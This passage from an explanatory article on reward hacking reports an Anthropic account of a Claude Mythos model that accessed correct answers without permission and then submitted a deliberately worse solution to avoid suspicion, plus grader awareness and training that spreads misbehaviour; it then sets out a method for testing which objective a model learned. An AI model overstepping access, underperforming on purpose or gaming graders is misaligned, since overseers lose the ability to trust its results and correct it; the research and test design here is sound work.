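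Højmark and colleagues also collect less controlled evidence from other models. According to Anthropic, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic also describes a Claude Mythos model that gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. The model may have been trying to avoid detection for its own sake, as an influence-seeker would, or it may have cared only about its score and expected suspicion to lower it.

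### What a model learns from a rewarded hack

Reward hacking in training can affect behaviour beyond the tasks where it occurred. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and by Wang and colleagues, which found that training on overt reward hacking led to more misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. Their explanation is that models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

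The effect depends partly on the model's instructions during training. MacDiarmid and colleagues were among those who tested *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt explicitly allows the hack. Suppose a model is rewarded for making a test pass without repairing the program. If it was told to repair the program, the reward favours seeking approval over following instructions. If it was told that any way of passing the test was fine, it followed its instructions, so the reward does not favour approval over them.

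Højmark and colleagues report that inoculation prompting reduces the wider misbehaviour but doesn't remove it, and that Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found it can still generalise badly. Even a partial effect matters for anyone who writes rewards, because a model can learn different things from the same action and reward depending on what the prompt asked for. Redwood suggests testing a model trained this way with a prompt that doesn't invite hacking. If the model still hacks, the permission in the training prompt can't explain it.

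### Separating cues that went together in training

The experiments on CoinRun and on o3 follow much the same plan, which a designer can adapt to other systems:

1. List what always went together with reward in training. For the CoinRun agent this was the coin, the wall and the right-hand side. For a language model, it might be the user's request, the visible tests and signs that someone is grading.
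2. Create cases in which these cues call for different actions, and write down in advance what each possible objective predicts.
3. Check that the system still has the skill to do the task in these cases. An agent that gets stuck halfway through a level reveals little about its goal.
4. Work out what a system that ignored the cue would do, as the baseline in CoinRun did for the coin.
5. Compare the system's behaviour across the cases, and repeat the comparison with systems trained from other random seeds.

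A single case is often not enough. Suppose a coding model has always earned its reward by writing correct programs that passed the visible tests, and the designer wants to know which of these it is pursuing, or whether it is pursuing the grader's approval. The designer puts a mistake in one of the visible tests. Some copies of the model learn that the grader uses this test, and others learn that it uses a separate, correct one:

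| Learned objective | Grader uses the faulty test | Grader uses a correct test |
|---|---|---|
| Do what the user asked | Correct program | Correct program |
| Pass the visible tests | Program that fits the mistake | Program that fits the mistake |
| Get the grader's approval | Program that fits the mistake | Correct program |

The designer needs both columns, because the first alone wouldn't distinguish a model that passes visible tests from one that seeks approval, and the second alone wouldn't distinguish a model that seeks approval from one that does what the user asked.

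Real results will be mixed. If the model fits the mistake in 75 per cent of runs when the grader uses the faulty test and in 30 per cent when it doesn't, its beliefs about the grader account for 45 percentage points. The remaining 30 per cent may come from a habit of passing visible tests, or from failing to notice the mistake. The designer can find out which by asking the model whether the test is right.

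The number of levels tested also matters. With 100 levels per agent, chance alone can produce a difference of 14 percentage points between two agents that collect the coin about equally often. Reliably detecting a difference as small as the 3.63 points in the CoinRun replication would take about 2,900 levels per agent.

If the test cases show that the system has learned the wrong objective, the designer can add similar cases to the training data, as Langosco and colleagues did with randomly placed coins. The designer then needs new test cases that separate the cues in ways the training data doesn't, because good behaviour on the old ones may only mean that the system has learned what is rewarded in those cases.
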